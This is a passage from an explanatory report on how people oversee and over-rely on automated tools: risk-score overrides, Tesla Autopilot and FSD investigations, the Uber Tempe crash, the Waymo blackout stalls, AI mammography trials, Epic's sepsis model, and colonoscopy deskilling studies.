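The workers used the tool selectively rather than ignoring it. Their decisions changed after it was introduced, and they followed its correct scores more often than the wrong ones it produced when it malfunctioned. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's history themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable second source of information, and neither did the Spokane doctors whose orders vanished.

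People may not catch every kind of error. The fault affected facts that workers could check, but they might see no sign that a model is slightly wrong about a whole type of family. The corrected score is also only a better estimate of risk, so we still don't know what would have happened to the child.

### Telling a good override from a bad one

An override is a safeguard when the official has relevant information that the tool lacks, as the Allegheny workers apparently did. If another official would have decided differently on the same facts, the override may be mostly noise, and if it depends on the defendant's race, it is bias. The Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants doesn't fit any of these descriptions, because their view of what a sentence is for differed from the purpose the tool was designed for.

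Outcomes can help distinguish skilled overrides from arbitrary ones, even though the agency never sees what detained people would have done. Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom would get into trouble if released. A judge detains 200 of the 1,000 anyway. If she picks them more or less at random, about 40 of them would have got into trouble, which leaves 160 among the 800 she releases, or 20%. If she chooses well and 80 of her 200 would have got into trouble, that leaves 120 among the 800, or 15%. The agency can observe the rate among the people she releases and compare it with the original 20%, which it can estimate from judges who release nearly everyone in this group if cases are assigned to judges at random.

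In 2023, economists ran a similar test on American bail judges, comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. This seems to conflict with the Dane County result, but that comparison did not hold the rate of cash bail fixed, so the formula's harshness counted against it. The two studies also covered different tools and places.

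To run such tests, an agency would have to record:

- the score and recommendation exactly as the official saw them, and the inputs, so that someone can recalculate them later;
- what the official would have decided before seeing the score;
- the reason for the override, including any fact missing from the tool's data;
- who decided, and how the case reached them; and
- what happened afterwards, whether or not the official followed the tool.

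Written reasons are the weakest item on this list, because officials can always find a respectable one. The agency should check the reasons against override rates for people of different races with the same score. It should also withhold the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did. Until it has done this, the agency doesn't know whether the score helps the people being scored, though withholding it may seem unfair to those whose cases go without it.

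## Driver assistance and robotaxis

Drivers of partly automated cars tend to rely too much on the system, whereas judges who receive a risk score often keep to their own view. After the car has steered well for some weeks, drivers may stop watching the road.

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. A robotaxi drives itself with nobody at the wheel. Engineers grade cars from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5. Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2, so the person is still the driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs Level 4 cars, which need no driver in the areas and conditions they are designed for.

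Level 2 systems give ordinary motorists the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought impossible for trained plant operators. Airline pilots train for this job and have a colleague beside them. A driver may get the system in an overnight software update with written notes, and Kahn and colleagues point out that nobody has to pass an exam. They cite research in which drivers began to misuse such systems after only a few trips. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls." At 70 miles per hour a car covers about 30 metres a second, so a driver who looks up late has far less time to react than the crew of Air France 447.

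### Autopilot from the first death to the recall

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Neither he nor the car braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2017 that it could not determine why he was inattentive, although Kahn and colleagues write that investigators found he had been watching a film.

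The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, closed its first investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use:

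| What the reviewers found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| An early version of FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully on | 377 | 15 |

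It is therefore wrong to describe these as nearly 1,000 crashes caused by Autopilot, because the reviewers set aside about two fifths of them.

For 109 crashes in the head-on group, the reviewers could work out how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and at least ten in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were attentive, so the requirements were too weak.

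The accidental switch-offs came from a different weakness. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering stopped but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. The problem resembles the Airbus crew's confusion over modes near Strasbourg. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the steering switching off. Other makers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed, which made it easier for the driver and the system to share the steering.

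Like other collections of accident reports, the review leaves out drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash, so it cannot show whether Autopilot makes crashes more likely.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, although it said it disagreed with the regulator's analysis. It issued a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when the driver turns on automated steering, and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received the update by January 2026, or nearly 99%, a rate that few recalls requiring a garage visit could match.

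But a high completion rate doesn't show that the remedy works. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024, and its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons: the agency had counted 20 relevant crashes in updated cars, its early tests had raised concerns, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. We can't tell from 20 crashes without a mileage figure whether the update reduced the risk, but a safeguard against inattention seems unlikely to help much if inattentive drivers can turn it off.

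### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

FSD also handles junctions and city streets, so the driver has more to supervise. By March 2026 the regulator had three open investigations into FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

The most advanced investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, and Sriram and Shepardson report that in the crashes under review it failed to detect glare or dust that blocked their view, or gave no warning until just before impact. A warning that late leaves the driver little time to take over. In March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. The case now covers 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

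NHTSA opened another case in October 2025, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Reuters (2025) counted 58 reports in the case, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports describe cars running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes from federal filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Parts of those filings are redacted, and a system that was engaged did not necessarily cause the crash.

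Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the regulator closed an inquiry in April 2026 into a Tesla feature that moves a parked car by phone. The inquiry covered about 100 crashes, none of which caused injuries.

### Tesla's defence, and why crash rates are hard to compare

Tesla says that it tells drivers to stay attentive, that they agree to do so, and that cars on Autopilot crash much less often than others. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, and put the American average at about one per 700,000 miles.

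People mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose every car, assisted or not, has 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 3 on other roads. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways but only 30% of their unassisted ones, the rates per million miles are

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 with assistance, and

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 without it.

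In this example, assistance seems to halve the risk but actually has no effect on it. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and their owners are not typical drivers.

Crash rates also depend on which crashes are counted. Tesla's published rates usually count crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. A company that counted only airbag crashes in its own cars, but all police-recorded crashes in everyone else's, would look more than five times safer for that reason alone. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because the car needs a phone signal and an undamaged antenna to report them. However, most of its rivals learn of a crash only when a customer complains, so a simple count of reports would make Tesla look worse than them. NHTSA says it did not rely on such a count.

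The regulator made a mistake in its 2017 report, which said that crashes fell by almost 40% after Tesla added automatic steering. A small research firm, Quality Control Systems, obtained the data and showed in 2019 that most of the cars had no complete mileage record for the period before the change. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59%. But those cars were only about 13% of the total, so the increase doesn't show that the steering was dangerous. A better test would compare the same drivers on the same roads with the system on and off, but Tesla has not published the data outsiders would need to do this.

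### Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
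| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Each time the software changed the label, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

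Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

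A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings. Vasquez had a television programme streaming on her phone. She looked down repeatedly during the trip, and the last time she did not look up until about a second before impact. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and failure to guard against complacency, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

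The operator is only partly a moral crumple zone, since she neglected her one job and would probably have seen Herzberg in time if she had been attentive. But Uber had removed the second operator and the backup brakes, and relied on one person's vigilance during long, uneventful night drives. Research on complacency had made such a lapse predictable for years. It seems wrong that only she faced prosecution, when she had the least power to change the arrangement.

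### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the blame for a crash, as one in Florida did in August 2025 over a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

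McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled, and 33% on Tesla. It assessed the victims' losses at US$129 million, which made Tesla's share about US$42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another US$200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

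Another jury could easily have chosen different numbers, but the split allows for the possibility that a driver behaved recklessly and that the manufacturer made such recklessness more likely. The Tempe prosecution could not account for both because it had a single defendant. The split also gives the manufacturer a financial reason to monitor drivers better. NHTSA had separately reached a similar view, calling Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on attention with a system that people could use almost anywhere. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

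### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis remove the inattentive driver but move some of the human work to a remote office. When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, the car can send a question to staff there, and it waits for the reply. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and a large number of cars sent requests at the same time.

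Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its fleet's deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

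Lights began to fail around noon, and the cars handled the outages for some hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests far exceeded their usual volume and answers slowed. At 5:46, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 and resumed it in most areas the next day.

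A simple model explains why the delays grew so quickly. If *r* requests arrive each minute and staff can answer *c*, then after *t* minutes the backlog is

(*r* − *c*)*t*,

provided that *r* is larger than *c*. Suppose 20 people each take half a minute per request, so that *c* is 40. At 35 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50 a minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. An increase of about 40% in requests has turned a short pause into a blocked junction. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars each remote worker covers.

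In ordinary traffic, cars' requests for help are largely unrelated, so a company can plan for the average. The power cut caused hundreds of cars to request the same kind of help at once, much as a shock can make many trading programs sell together. The stopped cars made the delays worse by blocking one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have added to the delay, for instance if staff did not give priority to cars that were blocking others. He says this is speculation. He also says that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply waits in a traffic lane for help where a human driver would not.

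Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by its fleet of 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car then drove on by itself. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve.

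A small number of stops can still do serious harm. The same authority reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed crews responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That fits the evidence, since the cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day. The company kept taking passengers for almost an hour after the backlog began.

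Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests to remote workers, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. It has also given its emergency-line staff more training. These changes would help in a similar outage, but an earthquake might also disable the mobile network, and then no remote worker could respond. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no issue that new rules should address. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in early January the company had refused to say how many cars stalled, citing trade secrets. It released the figures three weeks later.

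### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's evidence on injuries is favourable, and much better than Tesla's. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars with human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, and adjusted for where in each city the cars drove. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes, based on 127 million miles to September 2025.

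The researchers work for Waymo, but robotaxi companies must report crashes to the regulator, so outsiders can check much of the data. Insurance claims also support the researchers' findings. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two claims for bodily injury in 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have generated about 26.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles and we would expect only one or two in 127 million. The 2025 study also left out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

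Injury rates also exclude delays to emergency services, such as an ambulance waiting 40 minutes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency services and having near misses with cyclists and pedestrians, while probably reducing many of the usual risks. A city could count such delays separately, in minutes of obstruction per million miles, but would need the companies to release the data.

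Waymo has also had trouble with school buses and construction zones. It issued a software fix in November 2025 after its cars illegally passed school buses, but the regulator says most of the incidents it is now reviewing happened after the fix, according to CBT News. As with Tesla's recall, an update reached the whole fleet before anyone had shown that it worked. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Because it had added freeways as a separate step, it could withdraw from them and keep the rest of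 its service running.

Waymo's record is weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. General Motors' Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it later shut down. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Passengers in a Cybercab cannot take over, so Tesla will need to show that the car drives safely without anyone doing so, using mileage and injury figures that outsiders can check.

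## Diagnostic software and AI in medicine

Medical researchers can often test diagnostic software in a randomized trial, which is a stronger test than the crash records regulators mainly use to judge robotaxis. American clinics bought the first generation of software for reading breast X-rays without such a trial. Swedish researchers ran one on its successor.

### How computer-aided detection spread

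Screening mammography is an X-ray examination of the breasts for women without symptoms. About five in every thousand women screened have cancer, so radiologists mostly look at healthy tissue. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious spots on the images. The radiologist first read the images unaided, then switched on the marks, looked again and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

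The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, approved the first software for marking possible cancers on mammograms in 1998. In an influential 2001 study, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey followed 12,860 screenings in Texas. Radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and eight more after seeing the software's marks, an increase of 19.5%. But the study could not have found a decrease, because radiologists could add recalls after seeing the marks but could not cancel recalls they had already decided on. It also could not show how many cancers the radiologists would have found if they had not expected software to check their work.

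Medicare raised its payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Clinics earned the extra fee for each scan whether or not the software's marks led to a finding, and they did not have to show that their patients did better.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of about 429,000 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven clinics had installed CAD during the study, and the other 36 served as a comparison group. The results at the seven clinics were:

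| Measure | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The fall in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The increase in cancers detected was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

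The data ended in 2002, when radiologists at these clinics were still new to the software. A 2015 paper by Constance Lehman and colleagues covered 2003 to 2009, using more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Specificity was almost the same with CAD (91.6%) as without it (91.4%), so the extra false alarms may have been a temporary effect of adoption. But radiologists still did not find more cancers with CAD. They found 4.1 per 1,000 scans both with and without it, and sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without.

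Lehman's team also looked at 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53). A radiologist who catches 87% of cancers unaided would catch about 78% with it. The confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could be very small. If the effect is real, errors of omission are a likely explanation, since a radiologist may look less carefully at areas the software has left unmarked.

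### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial tested a newer kind of software, which learned to recognise cancer from large numbers of past mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists.

The AI gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious findings for them. If a share *d* of the examinations goes to two readers, the number of readings falls by

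(1 − *d*)/2.

The actual fall was 44.2%, which is what we would expect if about 12% of examinations had two readers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same women. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

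| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. They estimated a 12% decrease, with a confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial therefore narrowly met its target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

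The higher sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. Per 1,000 women, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared in the next two years. The other 1.2 would probably have caused no symptoms in that time. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and treating those would be unnecessary. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial measured neither deaths nor this kind of overdiagnosis.

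There are some encouraging signs that the extra detection matters. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the other group (75 compared with 89) and fewer of the larger ones (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

MASAI differed from the early CAD studies in three ways. The researchers assigned women at random so that the two groups would be alike, compared AI with the screening the women would otherwise have had, and waited two years to count the cancers each method had missed. Freer and Ulissey's study did none of these things. The trial also changed the radiologists' work, because AI replaced a second reader for most women, whereas CAD gave an American radiologist, usually working alone, more marks to check. So we can't tell how much of the better result comes from better software and how much from using it in a better way.

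American clinics do not use a second reader, so the fall in workload would not carry over to them. Evidence from Korea, where one radiologist also reads each scan, suggests that the gain in detection might carry over. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that cancer detection there rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support. The review also gives an average effect across the Korean study, the Swedish study and a second study from Sweden, but advises against using it because the studies asked different questions.

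In Germany, radiologists could choose whether to use AI on each examination, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found about 18% more cancers among women whose radiologists used it. The comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use AI, but it covers more than 460,000 women in ordinary practice. Neither study shows what happens after ten years of reading with AI, when some radiologists will never have worked without it.

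### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, developed a model that uses a patient's records to calculate a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone had tested it independently. Adoption was easy because these hospitals already had Epic's record system and could switch the model on.

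In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis score, covering 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong's team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83.

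At the alert threshold tested, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these patients (12%) had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 who did. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the 843. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 patients flagged. Staff have good reason to respond more slowly to alerts when so few of them change a patient's care.

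Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, which it said was necessary before live use. This is a fair objection to the alert counts, because a different threshold would have reduced either false alarms or missed cases, but not both. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The model also had a flaw that tuning the threshold could not fix. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score could rise because someone already suspected an infection. The model performed well mostly after doctors had begun to act. In 2024 another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, calculated an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture, a test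 for infection.

Unusual conditions made the alerts worse. In the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020, daily alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. Michigan's own hospital turned the alerts off that April.

A poor predictor can still help if it makes staff act sooner. In a randomized trial of about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues showed the model's warning to staff and also sent it to a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The Michigan studies measured only predictions, so they did not test how staff responded to them. The pharmacist may have contributed as much to the Cleveland result as the score did.

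In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic recommends that hospitals train it on their own patients' records. That should improve the predictions, but hospitals then run somewhat different models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the next. As Sánchez points out, doctors see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from that how the model performs across a hospital. Individual doctors therefore won't easily notice a bad model. A hospital can check its model by running it for a few months without showing staff the alerts, then comparing its scores with later diagnoses.

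### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at colonoscopy?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems draw a box around possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which this assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

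In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

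Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called the study the first real-world data that might indicate skill loss from AI in colonoscopy. Her caution is appropriate because the study had no comparison group of centres that did not use AI, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall in detection rate.

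One such change was a heavier workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors could miss more adenomas even if their skills had not declined.

The detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* reports a rate of 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although AI raises detection in most trials. Either the doctors lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, or something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without AI. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since three months is a short time for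 an experienced doctor to lose a skill.

The Polish doctors could also have changed their habits without losing skill. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes move less across the screen when AI is used to detect polyps. If the doctors kept this habit when they worked without AI, they would find fewer adenomas, but they might recover quickly once the AI was permanently removed.

### The Norwegian trial and other evidence

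Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether skills had declined after AI was withdrawn. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure needs no laboratory test but depends on the doctor's estimate of size. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

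| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to the Polish doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian interval excludes a lasting decline that large but does not rule out a smaller one.

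This result does not rule out a loss of skill. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they also gained experience over the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, and that could hide a loss. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

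Detection also depends on the mix of patients. In the Norwegian data, doctors found polyps in 56% of patients who came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 30% of those with symptoms. At those rates, detection would fall by 6 points if patients with symptoms replaced about 22 of every 100 who would have come for a check. That would be a large shift for three months, and Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, so the mix alone probably does not explain the Polish result.

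Two other studies found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after hospitals introduced it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results, but it included only six endoscopists.

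These findings are compatible if doctors become less attentive while they use AI regularly and recover after it is gone. No study has tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving AI to a random half of the endoscopists at several hospitals and comparing both groups' unaided work during the months of use and again after the AI is removed. Even if the effect is temporary, the Polish result matters to a hospital that depends on AI every day, because its doctors would be least attentive when the system failed.

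### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test automation bias more easily than skill loss, because they can deliberately give doctors wrong advice without putting patients at risk. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

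In a smaller study of errors of omission, ten British screening readers caught 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when working alone, but only 39% when working with the AI. This is compatible with the good results in Sweden, because AI can mislead readers badly on a few cancers and still help overall. Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 points. Readers would then miss 3.2 more cancers in every 100, and would break even if the AI improved their sensitivity on the other 90 by about 3.6 points.

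In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. This percentage matters because some genetic tests are reliable only if at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells.

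With AI, the estimates were more accurate on average. But in 38 of 560 cases (7%), someone whose estimate had been on the correct side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side, agreeing with the AI. The AI corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases, so harmful changes slightly outnumbered helpful ones at the point where a doctor would use the estimate.

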